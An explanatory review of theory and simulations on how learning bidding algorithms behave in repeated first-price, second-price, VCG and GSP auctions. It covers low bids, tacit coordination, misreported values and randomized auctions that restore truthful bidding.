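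A first-price auction earns the seller more here. With the same values and algorithms, the favourite again always wins, but it pays about 0.5. The favourite pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid only just enough to win. If the runner-up started bidding 0.2, the favourite would learn to bid slightly more than 0.2, and the runner-up could then win at a profit by bidding 0.4. The runner-up therefore keeps getting feedback that pushes its bids up. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that mean-based learners reach this outcome, up to the size of the grid step, provided their play settles into a single long-run distribution.

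### Lying to one's own program

In advertising, a bidding program's owner typically enters a value for a click, and the program maximises profit as if that value were the true one. Kolumbus and Nisan show that when the bidders are learning programs, an owner can gain by entering a false value, even in a truthful auction.

Suppose an owner values the item at 0.4 and the rival's program has a value of 0.5. If the owner reports 0.4, its program becomes the runner-up, loses almost every auction and earns nothing. If the owner reports 1, its program becomes the favourite in the example above and wins almost every auction at an average price of 0.27, so the owner earns 0.13 per auction.

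This doesn't contradict the proof that truthful bidding is weakly dominant, because that proof assumes the rival's bids are fixed. If the rival kept bidding 0.5, the lie would cost the owner 0.1 per auction. The lie pays because it also changes what the rival's program learns. Once the owner's program bids above 0.5, the rival's program loses every auction and has no reason to raise its low bids.

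In the simulations, the more the owner overstates its value, the more it profits. When bids are in steps of 0.1 and the program starts with equal weight on every bid, a reported value of 0.6 gives it seven possible bids, one of which is above 0.5. With a report of 1, five of eleven are above 0.5, and with a report of 5, 45 of 51 are. A program with a higher reported value therefore bids below 0.5 less often in the opening rounds, so the rival's program has fewer chances to learn that higher bids can win.

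The rival's owner can't easily undo this. To win, it would have to report more than 1, and its program would then face a runner-up with a reported value of 1. The theorem implies that it would pay at least 0.5 on average, because the runner-up's higher bids are at least as likely as its lower ones. The rival's owner values the item at only 0.5, so it would make no profit. It may as well keep losing, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

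Kolumbus and Nisan find many such equilibria between owners. The winner reports the highest possible value. The loser earns nothing and can report a wide range of values without changing that. But the price is close to half the loser's report, so the seller can't predict its revenue. The seller would get about 0.3 an auction if the loser reported 0.6, but only about 0.1 if it reported 0.2. In a first-price auction, by contrast, owners gain almost nothing by lying, because the winner pays roughly the runner-up's reported value, as in a second-price auction with truthful bidders.

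Owners can gain by lying to their programs about their payoffs, even when one action is strictly dominant. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two actions per player, in which one player earns 2 if both owners are honest. If that player's owner exaggerates one of its payoffs, its program uses the dominated action half the time. The rival's program then switches towards an action that suits the first player better, which raises the first player's true payoff to nearly 3.5. A regret-minimising program would never give up profit to influence its rival on its own, but its owner can make it do so by misreporting payoffs.

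Lying doesn't always help the owners as a group. In an example with two competing producers, each owner understates its costs to make its program produce more, but both programs then produce too much and each owner's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50. In the auction example, the lie hurts the rival's owner, who would have won practically every auction at a profit of more than 0.1 if both had reported honestly.

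*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* studies regret-minimising programs that can also pay each other. Their owners choose a rule for these payments in advance and then leave the bidding to the programs. In a second-price auction where bidders have distinct values, owners always have an incentive to introduce payments, and in some of the resulting equilibria the seller's long-run revenue is almost zero.

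A very small payment can influence a runner-up that earns zero from all its losing bids. Suppose the favourite's program pays 0.01 whenever the runner-up bids 0. With values of 1 and 0.5, and the favourite bidding above 0.5, the runner-up does strictly better by bidding 0 than by bidding 0.5. Once the runner-up has learned this, the favourite makes 0.99 per auction instead of 0.73.

### Other deterministic truthful auctions

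Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that no deterministic truthful auction avoids the problem unless the runner-up learns much faster than the favourite. An auction is deterministic if the bids alone decide who wins.

In any deterministic truthful auction where the seller never pays the bidders, a loser pays nothing and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The seller could, for example, count one bidder's bids at only 80 percent. If that bidder bids 0.5, its rival needs to bid 0.4 to win and pays that amount. But every losing bid still earns zero, as in a second-price auction. Once the favourite stops making bids that the runner-up could beat, the runner-up has nothing more to learn from.

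Aggarwal and colleagues' theorem covers two multiplicative-weights bidders with fixed values, where the winner would make a profit if both bid truthfully. With enough auctions, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the losing bidder keeps positive probability on every bid from 0 to its value, unless its step size becomes arbitrarily large relative to the winner's as the number of auctions grows.

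### Why the ratio of learning rates matters

A favourite with a smaller step size takes longer to drop its low bids. The number of rounds in which the runner-up could win is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the favourite's step size, and so is the final lead of the runner-up's truthful bid. Multiplicative weights multiplies this lead by the runner-up's step size before taking the exponential, so the result depends on the ratio of the runner-up's step size to the favourite's.

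Suppose the favourite's step size is 0.001, and the runner-up's truthful bid ends with a total lead of 200 over a bid of 0. If the runner-up's step size is also 0.001, the truthful bid becomes $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, times as likely as a bid of 0. With a step size of 0.01 it becomes about 7.4 times as likely, and with 0.1 it becomes about 485 million times as likely.

Bids close to the truth are harder to eliminate. If the truthful bid finishes only 10 ahead of the bid one step lower, even a step size of 0.1 makes the truthful bid just 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore need the ratio of step sizes to grow without limit. They prove that, under this condition, the runner-up becomes truthful with probability approaching 1 in a second-price auction and in many other deterministic truthful auctions.

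Sellers can't count on the runner-up being the faster learner. Bidders commonly use a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ auctions, and if both do, the ratio of their step sizes is 1. If bidders choose their step sizes before they draw their values from the same distribution, the runner-up is the faster learner at most half the time. The runner-up's owner also has no financial reason to choose a faster program, since truthful losing bids only raise the price its rival pays.

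### What a reserve price can recover

A reserve price is the lowest price at which the seller will sell the item. Myerson proved in 1981 that a second-price auction with the right reserve price brings in as much revenue as any auction can, provided the bidders are rational and their values come from the same well-behaved distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues show that this is not true for learning bidders.

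If two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and bid truthfully, the seller earns 1/3 on average without a reserve price and about 0.42 with the best reserve price, 0.5. If the runner-up instead bids uniformly at random between 0 and its value, average revenue falls to 1/6 without the reserve price and about 0.38 with it. The reserve price prevents most of the loss because the winner never pays less than 0.5. But when both values are above 0.5, the seller still gets less than the runner-up's value.

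### How randomness restores the incentive

A seller can give the runner-up a reason to bid truthfully by letting it win occasionally. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a "staircase auction" for two bidders, in which the seller tosses a coin to pick one bidder and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to its bid. A bidder that bids 0.5 gets the item a quarter of the time. The seller sets the payments so that bidding truthfully is best.

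One way to run this auction is to draw a random price between 0 and 1 for the chosen bidder, and to sell at that price if the bid is at least as high. Ignoring the grid, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ then makes an expected profit of

$$\frac{vb}{2}-\frac{b^2}{4}=\frac{v^2}{4}-\frac{(v-b)^2}{4}.$$

The last term is the loss from an untruthful bid, and it doesn't depend on the rival's bid. A runner-up with a value of 0.5 loses 0.0025 a round by bidding 0.4, and 0.0625 by bidding 0, even if the favourite always bids 1. The truthful bid is now strictly better than every other bid, so its lead in total payoff grows every round and any mean-based learner eventually bids truthfully.

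When bidders with values 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, the staircase auction alone earns the seller only about 0.31, against 0.5 in a second-price auction. But the seller can use the staircase auction in a random 10 percent of rounds and the second-price auction in the rest. Truthful bidding is still strictly best if the bidders have to bid before they know which auction they are in. Once both bidders are truthful, the seller earns about 0.48 a round, compared with the 0.27 that the second-price auction alone earns from learning bidders. The drawback is that the runner-up gets the item in 2.5 percent of rounds and nobody gets it in another 2.5 percent.

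The mixture also removes most of the incentive to lie, because each program now learns to bid its reported value whatever the other owner reports. If the owner with a value of 0.4 reported 1, they would pay about 0.5 in most rounds and lose money.

#### The cost of teaching the runner-up

A smaller share $q$ of staircase rounds costs the seller less revenue later but slows learning. With a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the runner-up needs a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}/q$ to become truthful, and the seller loses revenue in the meantime. After that, the staircase rounds cost the seller a further amount proportional to $qT$. The total loss is smallest when $q$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, and it is then of order $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can achieve a loss of lower order if the seller has to use the same rules throughout.

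The seller can reduce the loss to about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, by changing the rules once. It runs the staircase auction until the bidders are truthful, then switches permanently to the second-price auction. Truthful bidding remains weakly dominant after the switch, so the lead that the truthful bid has built up can't shrink. The seller has to fix the time of the switch in advance, since bidders might otherwise have a reason to influence it.

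For 100 million auctions, $T^{3/4}$ is a million and $\sqrt{T}$ is only 10,000, though these figures leave out constants that can be large. The bound for the two-stage method is also proportional to $\Delta^2\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of bid levels. With 100 levels, this is as large as $T$, so the bound guarantees the seller very little. The bound grows with $\Delta$ because a runner-up who underbids by one step loses only about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ in each staircase round, and the paper proves that no other truthful auction for two bidders can make this loss larger in order of magnitude. Randomness is a convincing remedy in theory, but it may take a very long time to work on a fine grid.

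### Domination-avoiding learners

Nisan and Zerah's theorem on repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions covers learners that they call domination-avoiding. Such a learner almost never uses an action that has nearly always been worse than some other action. More precisely, a bid $b$ is "$\delta$-empirically dominated" by $b'$ after $t$ rounds if

$$\#\{s\le t:\ r_s(b)\ge r_s(b')\}\le\delta t,$$

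where $r_s(b)$ is the reward that $b$ would have brought in round $s$. With $\delta=0.01$, the bid $b'$ must have been strictly better in at least 99 percent of rounds. A round in which both bids earn the same counts against domination.

The class is large and includes mean-based learners (restarted over ever longer periods if they need to know the number of rounds in advance), multiplicative weights with a declining step size, and learners with low internal regret, which would gain almost nothing by replacing every use of one action with another. It also includes learners that keep separate records for a finite number of situations and use a domination-avoiding method in each.

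In Nisan and Zerah's market, two sellers compete on price, and repeated elimination leaves only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price. Domination-avoiding sellers therefore can't keep prices high. By the same reasoning, two domination-avoiding bidders who both value the item at 1 would end up making the highest bid on Banchio and Skrzypacz's grid.

When the values are 1 and 0.5, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the runner-up bids truthfully, because all of the runner-up's losing bids give it the same payoff. Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem also shows that the result can't be extended to weakly dominated bids. Multiplicative weights with a constant step size is mean-based and therefore domination-avoiding, but two learners that use it leave the price below the runner-up's value forever.

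Domination avoidance doesn't guarantee that a bidder becomes truthful, even when values change. Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.5 and its rival bids each of the ten levels from 0.1 to 1 equally often. A bid of 0.5 earns more than a bid of 0.1 in at most 40 percent of rounds, and the two earn the same in the rest. A program that bid 0.1 until that bid became empirically dominated would satisfy the definition but never become truthful. Mean-based learners do drop 0.1, because they compare average rewards and 0.5 has the higher average.

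#### Q-learners that count future rewards

A Q-learner falls outside the class of domination-avoiding learners because of the weight it gives to future rewards. Its memory alone wouldn't exclude it, since a domination-avoiding learner may also keep separate records for different situations.

In a bid rotation, two bidders with a value of 1 might take turns winning at a price of 0.05. The bidder whose turn it is to lose could earn 0.025 on average by matching the winner's bid of 0.95. A domination-avoiding learner that kept a separate record for the rounds it is supposed to lose would learn to do this, and the rotation would break down.

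A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 might not take the 0.025. Waiting its turn and then earning 0.95 every other round is worth about 47 in discounted profit. If taking the 0.025 led both bidders to bid 0.95 from then on, it would be worth only 2.5. Nisan and Zerah see the main limitation of their class as its exclusion of sufficiently clever learners, such as those with this kind of foresight. The theorem leaves open whether such learners will coordinate. Feng and colleagues gave deep Q-networks a memory of the previous round, and the networks still bid approximately truthfully.

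### How these results fit with truthful bidding under changing values

The proofs for fixed and for changing values both rely on a truthful bid's lead never being able to shrink. They reach different conclusions because the lead stops growing with fixed values once the runner-up always loses, whereas with changing values the runner-up in one auction may be the favourite in the next, so it keeps getting evidence that truthful bids are better.

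| Setting | Lead of the runner-up's truthful bid | Runner-up's bids in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, similar step sizes | Stops growing early | Spread from 0 to its value |
| Fixed values, runner-up's step size far larger | Stops growing early, but has a far larger effect | Truthful |
| Fixed values, some staircase rounds | Grows in every round | Truthful |
| New values each round, random opening | Keeps growing on average | Truthful with high probability |

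For multiplicative weights, a long enough random opening could make the runner-up truthful even with fixed values. With 100 million auctions, a step size of 0.0001 and ten bid levels, a truthful bid of 0.5 gains 0.005 a round on a bid of 0.4 while the rival bids at random. After 10 million random rounds, the lead is about 50,000, which makes the truthful bid about 150 times as likely as 0.4. That lead remains when the favourite starts winning every auction. The mean-based property alone doesn't guarantee this.

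Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same. Even rare changes in the ranking can push the runner-up towards bidding its value. Suppose the favourite bids 1 in 99 percent of auctions and 0.3 in the rest, while the runner-up's value is always 0.5. In those rare auctions, a bid of 0.5 earns 0.2 and a bid of 0.1 earns nothing, so the truthful bid earns 0.002 more per auction on average. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the runner-up is about 7 times as likely to bid 0.5 as 0.1 after a million auctions, and hundreds of millions of times as likely after 100 million.

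But a bid of 0.4 also beats 0.3, at the same price, so the runner-up would learn only to bid more than 0.3. To learn to bid exactly its value, 0.5, it has to face rival bids at every level around 0.5, which is why Feng and colleagues require every rival value to be possible.

Advertising markets have features of both settings. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that an advertiser's value can stay stable for a day or a week, while its program may take part in a very large number of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to be smaller in practice than in their simulations, because many advertisers may compete and participants' values vary from auction to auction. Competition among losing bidders would reduce the seller's loss even if none of them became truthful. If nine losing bidders all had a value of 0.5 and independently spread their bids evenly between 0 and 0.5, the highest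 of their bids would average 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a single losing bidder.

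## Simulations of bidders that each maximise their own profit

The theorems for fixed values don't cover Q-learners, so the evidence about them comes from simulations. Two sets of results seem to conflict. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learners in a second-price auction bid as high as the rules allow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) found that Q-learners in VCG auctions keep bidding below their values. In their simplest case, the seller loses more than a third of its revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same value in their main runs, while Decarolis and colleagues gave them different values, which usually left at least one bidder with nothing to gain from a higher bid.

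### Two bidders with the same value

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, between two Q-learners who each valued the item at 1 and could bid at most 0.95. In the second-price auction, both bidders settled on 0.95 and the seller earned 0.95. In the first-price auction, the seller earned only 0.24 on average, and the final bids varied widely between runs. Rational bidders in a one-off first-price auction with these bid levels would bid 0.9 or 0.95.

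The low first-price bids are a case of tacit coordination. Punishment doesn't explain the low bids, because a program that keeps no record of past auctions can't punish a rival for an earlier bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz got the same second-price result when they added a third bidder, and when they added a bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. They also started both programs with a strong preference for a low bid, 0.4. With enough random bidding, the second-price bidders climbed back to the competitive level, but the first-price bidders did not.

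More competition raised bids in first-price auctions, but not to the fully competitive level. Three bidders ended up at low bids less often than two did, but raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored much of the coordination. Against the random extra bidder, the two learners mostly bid 0.6 or 0.65, while two perfectly coordinated bidders would have bid 0.5.

### How first-price bidders return to low bids

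Suppose both bidders bid 0.3 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 a round on average. Eventually one of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid. The other bidder now loses every time, so its estimate of the profit from bidding 0.3 falls and it starts trying other bids. The search pauses when the two bids match again, for example at 0.35.

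When both bidders bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 each earned when both bid 0.3. The estimate for bidding 0.35 therefore falls. But a Q-learner updates only the estimate of the bid it places, so the estimate for 0.3 can still reflect the earlier, higher profits. Once the estimate for 0.3 is higher than the one for 0.35, the bidders go back to 0.3, and the cycle can start again. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the rate of random bidding at 0.1 percent for 100 million auctions, the first-price bidders kept moving among several low bids.

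In a second-price auction, a bidder gains nothing by staying close to its rival's bid. Against a rival bid of 0.3, every higher bid earns 0.7, so a bidder has no reason to prefer 0.35 to 0.9. The next time the two bids match, they tend to be higher. Bidders are also less likely to follow each other down from high bids. If both bid 0.95 and one tries 0.5, the other would gain in a first-price auction by dropping to 0.55. In a second-price auction, it already pays only 0.5 and has no reason to move.

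Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. In one test, the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. Any weight on the winner's own bid removes the dominant strategy, which only the second-price auction has, yet bidders still reached the competitive level every time when that weight was small. This is evidence against the explanation that learners are simply good at finding a dominant strategy. In another test, the results hardly changed when the programs could experiment only one step above or below their current bid. This is evidence against the explanation that random experiments rarely find a profitable first-price bid because many higher bids cost too much.

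In the last test, the experimenters made the programs sometimes try the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the best one. With this added pull towards low bids, second-price bidders now also tended to end up below the competitive level, so equal values don't protect the seller from every kind of learner.

The bidders could have made more profit by coordinating on 0.05, the lowest bid. They rarely did, because a bid of 0.05 almost never wins while the other bidder is still bidding at random, so it looks bad at first. Banchio and Skrzypacz confirmed this by adding negative bids, which can never win. A bid of 0.05 then did well against nearly 30 percent of random bids, and the bidders coordinated on the lowest bids more often. Bids below a reserve price have the same effect. A reserve of 0.2 removed the lower first-price bids but did not raise the rest by 0.2.

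#### Showing bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, it also started telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. This full feedback lets a bidding program update all its estimates after every auction. In 500 simulations with this kind of updating, revenue from first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level.

The extra information prevents the return to low bids. After both bidders move from 0.3 to 0.35, each sees in every auction that 0.3 would have earned nothing, so the outdated estimate for 0.3 quickly falls. Each also sees that bidding one step higher would have won every time, so the bids climb step by step. Random experiments occasionally lower both bids together, but the bids then climb again.

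### Unequal values and several slots

Decarolis and colleagues studied auctions for advertising slots, with two to five bidders whose values per click all differ. Each bidder is a Q-learner that keeps a separate list of estimates for each possible combination of bids in the previous auction. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor 0.95. Each run lasts 1.5 million auctions. All bids are random at first, and the share of random bids falls to 37 percent after 100,000 auctions and to almost zero by the end. The results are averages over 50 runs.

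The initial estimates are random numbers centred on the bidder's own value. In a second version, the "informed" start, each estimate begins at the long-run profit the bid would earn if all rivals bid at random. The table gives the VCG results. Truthful revenue is what the seller would earn if everyone bid their value, and "equilibrium" means a Nash equilibrium.

| Values per click | Clicks per slot | Average bids | Truthful revenue | Revenue | Runs in equilibrium | Revenue, informed start | Runs in equilibrium, informed start |
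|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1.87, 0.63 | 2 | 1.27 | 100% | 1.26 | 100% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5, 2 | 2.37, 1.78, 0.86 | 10 | 8.76 | 100% | 7.50 | 100% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2 | 4.29, 3.73, 2.85, 1.99, 0.91 | 96 | 90.9 | 58% | 91.25 | 100% |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 4, 2, 1 | 83.0, 78.2, 55.2, 27.9 | 390 | 348.9 | 38% | 364.8 | 90% |
| 15, 10, 5 | 100, 3, 1 | 11.8, 8.8, 4.9 | 990 | 871.2 | 100% | 851.4 | 100% |
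| 16, 15, 14 | 3, 2, 1 | 14.0, 13.4, 12.2 | 43 | 37.5 | 0% | 40.4 | 0% |

With a single slot, VCG is the same as a second-price auction. The slot brings two clicks, so revenue of 1.27 means the winner pays about 0.63 a click, although the runner-up values a click at 1. Every run is still an equilibrium, because the winner bids more than 1 and the runner-up can't outbid that at a profit. Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem predicts a similar outcome for multiplicative weights.

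The seller loses a smaller share of its revenue when there are several slots. In the five-bidder auction, the loss is about 5 percent, though in 42 percent of runs some bidder could have done better with a different bid.

A run can fail the equilibrium test even when a bidder could gain very little by changing its bid. With values of 16, 15 and 14 and an informed start, the average bids are 14.19, 13.79 and 13.31. The lowest bidder gets the third slot free, for a profit of 14. If it bid 14, it would win the second slot, with two clicks worth 28, and pay 13.79. Its profit would be 14.21, and this gain of 0.21 is enough to disqualify the run.

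#### Why the initial estimates matter

In the five-bidder auction, each bidder can choose among 25 bids, so there are about 9.8 million combinations of past bids. Each bidder keeps 25 estimates for every combination, or 244 million in total, and updates one per auction. After 1.5 million auctions, more than 99 percent of a bidder's estimates still have their initial values. In the two-bidder auction, each bidder keeps only 3,375 estimates and updates each of them hundreds of times on average.

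This difference fits the results. An informed start barely affects the two-bidder auction, but it raises the share of five-bidder runs in equilibrium from 58 to 100 percent. It also puts the bids in the right order in every run of all six auctions, compared with only 58 percent of runs for values of 16, 15 and 14 under the random start. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that better-informed bidders pay the seller less, but with the informed start VCG revenue falls in three auctions and rises in the other three.

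An informed start doesn't make the runner-up truthful in the two-bidder auction, even though its truthful bid begins with the highest estimate. If the same situation keeps recurring, each loss lowers the estimate of the runner-up's current bid by 2.5 percent, until another bid has a higher estimate and the runner-up switches to it. Under multiplicative weights, the truthful bid would keep its lead.

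Longer training helps the seller somewhat. Decarolis and colleagues repeated the GSP experiments with 15 million auctions and more exploration. With one slot, where the GSP auction is a second-price auction, the runner-up's average bid rose from 0.65 to about 0.8, still below its value of 1. The kind of initial estimate now made almost no difference to that bid.

### Coordination or indifference

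Low bids could mean that the programs have learned to help each other, or only that some have no reason to bid more. The best evidence on this question comes from *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, in which Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated three bidders, with values of 3, 2 and 1, competing for two ad slots that receive 5 and 2 clicks.

In the GSP runs, the bidder with a value of 1 got no slot and kept switching among bids from 0.2 to 1, all of which earned it nothing. Its bids averaged 0.6, the midpoint of that range. The programs normally chose at random among bids with equal estimates. When they chose the lowest such bid instead, this bidder bid 0.2, and when they chose the highest, it bid 1. A different tie-breaking rule should not have raised its bid to its full value if it had been bidding low to help its rivals.

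A bidder without a slot pays nothing in a VCG auction either, and its average bid there was also about 0.6. Indifference therefore seems enough to explain the low bids of bidders that always lose.

#### The middle bidder

The behaviour of the bidder with a value of 2 is harder to explain, because it wins the second slot. Decarolis and colleagues compared two kinds of Q-learner. The better-informed kind remembers all bids from the previous auction and calculates what each of its own possible bids would have earned. The simpler kind has no memory and learns only from its own rewards. In the VCG auction, the bidder with a value of 2 bid 1.21 on average with the better-informed kind and 1.94 with the simpler kind.

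With these click rates, the seller's revenue is three times the middle bid plus four times the lowest bid, so we can calculate how much each low bid costs the seller.

| Program | Middle bid | Lowest bid | Revenue | Loss from the middle bid | Loss from the lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No memory, own rewards only | 1.94 | 0.62 | 8.30 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Memory and rewards of all bids | 1.21 | 0.60 | 6.02 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

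Without memory, nearly all of the loss comes from the indifferent losing bidder. With memory, most of it comes from the middle bidder.

In the GSP auction, the middle bidder settled on 1.2, the lowest bid above the losing bidder's value. To see why it bid so little, the researchers forced it to bid more. The losing bidder then spread its bids over a wider range, up to just below the middle bidder's bid. All those bids lose, so the losing bidder has no reason to avoid them, but they raise the middle bidder's price per click. Suppose the middle bidder bids 1.6 instead of 1.2. The losing bidder's bids would average 0.8 if spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.4, compared with 0.6 if spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. The middle bidder gets two clicks, so it would pay 0.4 more per auction.

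The middle bidder needs both memory and foresight to learn this. Its average bid in the GSP auction rose from 1.2 to 1.47 when the researchers removed the weight on future rewards, and to 1.49 when they removed its memory instead. In another test, they made the middle bidder raise its bid to 1.6 for one auction after learning had finished. The losing bidder responded by bidding higher, and all three returned to their usual bids within two to five auctions.

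That response looks like a punishment, but the losing bidder gains nothing from the return to low bids. The middle bidder also gives up no profit in the current auction by holding its bid down. In a VCG auction, any bid between those of its two rivals wins the second slot at the same price. The middle bidder takes account of how its bid affects later prices, so it is not purely indifferent among these bids. But the pattern is weaker than a bargain in which each side gives up profit now to keep the other cooperating. The tests covered only GSP auctions, so the same explanation for the low VCG bid of 1.21 is likely but not certain.

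The same freedom exists in the five-bidder VCG auction, where the bidder with a value of 4 wins the second slot and pays the same price with any bid between about 2.9 and 4.2. Its average bid of 3.73 accounts for 2.7 of the 5 that the seller loses, while the bidder without a slot accounts for only 0.7.

#### When the average bid equals the value

Indifference can also produce bids that look truthful. Decarolis and colleagues tested a second type of program, a small neural network that learns which bids would have done best against the rivals' previous bids. In the one-slot auction with values of 2 and 1, these programs bid 2.04 and 1.04 on average, and the seller earned 2.07, slightly more than under truthful bidding.

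This doesn't show that the runner-up had learned its best strategy. Against a favourite who bids 2, every bid from 0.2 to 1.8 loses, so the training treats them all as equally good, including those above the runner-up's value. Bids spread evenly over that range would average 1. The seller's revenue was also much less certain than with Q-learners, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.78 to 2.36, compared with 1.23 to 1.37.

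A similar doubt applies to the runs with an extra bidder that bids at random. Adding this bidder raised the average bid of the favourite Q-learner from 1.87 to 1.93 and that of the runner-up from 0.65 to 0.96. The favourite now has a strict reason to bid exactly 2, because it meets prices both just below and just above its value. But the runner-up still loses to the favourite in almost every auction, whatever the random bidder does, so its higher average isn't good evidence that it has learned to bid truthfully.

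### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is the difference in values. Equal values give both bidders a small but strict incentive to bid 0.95, but with values of 2 and 1, the lower-value bidder has no such incentive once the other bids above 1.

The biggest other difference between the programs is that Decarolis and colleagues gave theirs a memory. But losing bids can be low without memory, since the losing bidder's average bid in the VCG auction was about 0.6 with or without it.

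Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment with values of 1 and 0.83 complicates this explanation. The second-price bids concentrated around 0.83, although the runner-up still had nothing to gain from a high losing bid. The small gap between the values may be the reason. Only three of the 19 allowed bids are above 0.83, so the favourite has to learn to bid one of those three before the runner-up stops winning. With values of 2 and 1, ten of the 15 allowed bids are above the runner-up's value. The runner-up with a value of 0.83 may therefore have had more chances to learn that high bids can win. Unequal values make low bids possible but don't guarantee a price far below the runner-up's value.

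Equal values don't guarantee a high price either. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, gave all bidders a value of 1 and ran 1,024 simulations of 100,000 auctions each. The simulations varied ten features of the market and the Q-learners, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the reserve price, the learning rate and the discount factor. Average revenue was almost the same in both formats, at 0.819 for first-price and 0.813 for second-price auctions.

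Rawat's estimated effects imply that second-price revenue averaged about 0.93 with four bidders but only 0.70 with two, well below the 0.95 that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. The difference in the highest allowed bid, which is 1 in Rawat's auctions and 0.95 in theirs, probably contributes to this gap, perhaps considerably. If one bidder bids 1, the other earns zero whether it matches that bid, bids 0.3 or bids 0. Two bidders with the same value can then end up like a favourite and a runner-up. Banchio and Skrzypacz chose the lower limit to rule out this indifference.

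Rawat's first-price bidders also brought the seller more revenue than those of Banchio and Skrzypacz. Even for two patient bidders that learn only from their own rewards, the estimated effects imply that second-price revenue is only about 0.02 higher than first-price revenue, compared with 0.71 higher in the earlier study. These estimates average over other features, such as reserve prices of 0 and 0.5, and leave out interactions among three or more features. They still suggest that the very low first-price bids in the earlier study depend on particular settings of the learner and the market.

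### The effect of information

Giving bidders more information helped the seller in one study and hurt the seller in another. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidders in first-price auctions bid competitively when told the lowest bid that would have won. In simulations by Decarolis and colleagues, hiding rivals' bids raised the seller's revenue by 22 percent in GSP auctions and 38 percent in VCG auctions.

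The two results are compatible, because a program can use the same information in two ways. It can work out what its other bids would have earned, or it can remember what its rivals did and adjust to it. The first-price bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz could only do the first. When GSP bidders were limited in the same way, revenue was 8.65, almost the same as the 8.76 the seller earned when it hid rivals' bids. Revenue fell to 7.2 only when the bidders could also remember past bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that feedback could backfire in first-price auctions if bidders used it to track recent bids and take turns winning.

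### Other algorithms and bidders with budgets

Rawat also tested programs other than Q-learners. LinUCB predicts the reward of each bid from what the bidder observes, and adds a bonus for bids whose rewards are still uncertain. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for each bid at random and chooses the bid with the highest draw. Two other programs use pacing to manage a budget. The table gives average revenue per auction over all the market conditions in each experiment. Revenue is comparable only within a row, because the values and reserve prices differ between rows.

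| Program | Bidders' values | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Always 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| Q-learning | New each round | 0.432 | 0.486 |
| LinUCB | New each round | 0.411 | 0.507 |
| Thompson sampling | New each round | 0.486 | 0.532 |
| Multiplicative pacing | New each round | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| Pacing with a feedback controller | New each round | 4.11 | 3.19 |

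In the experiment with changing values, the Q-learners did not underbid overall in second-price auctions. Second-price revenue was 0.486, somewhat above the average of about 0.44 that both formats would have earned in equilibrium. This agrees with the theory in that new values give every bidder something to compete for, but it does not show that the Q-learners were truthful, because in two thirds of the market conditions a bidder's value also depended on information that only its rivals had, so it could not simply bid its value.

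Rawat tested no deep reinforcement learning, the method with which Feng and colleagues obtained truthful or nearly truthful bids.

In all four experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any other feature. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 percent of its average for Q-learners with a constant value, and by 57 percent for LinUCB. Individual bidders did not necessarily become more truthful, because competition among losing bidders raises the price even if they all underbid.

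#### Why pacing reverses the ranking

The pacing programs earn the seller more in first-price auctions, which is the reverse of the result for bandits. Each bidder has a budget for 1,000 auctions. A multiplicative pacing program that aims for profit bids

$$b=\frac{v}{1+\mu},$$

where $v$ is its value and $\mu$ rises when it spends too fast and falls when it spends too slowly. If the budget is ample, $\mu$ falls to nearly zero and the program bids almost its full value in either format. In a second-price auction, that is the right bid. In a first-price auction, it leaves the winner with almost no profit.

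In half of the runs with multiplicative pacing, the programs tried to maximise the total value they won instead of their profit. Rawat's estimates imply that the first-price format earned the seller about 0.73 more per auction from the profit-seeking programs and almost nothing more from the others. Much of the first-price advantage therefore seems to come from a bidding rule that doesn't lower its bids when winners pay what they bid. The advantage might shrink if profit-seeking programs could learn to lower their bids.

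The controller version aims even more directly at spending the budget. It multiplies the bidder's value by a factor of up to 1.5 and raises that factor whenever spending is behind schedule, so it can bid more than the item is worth to the bidder. With ample budgets, the first-price format earned the seller about 1.70 more per auction. With tight budgets, the difference was only 0.13, because the bidders had little money to spend in either format.

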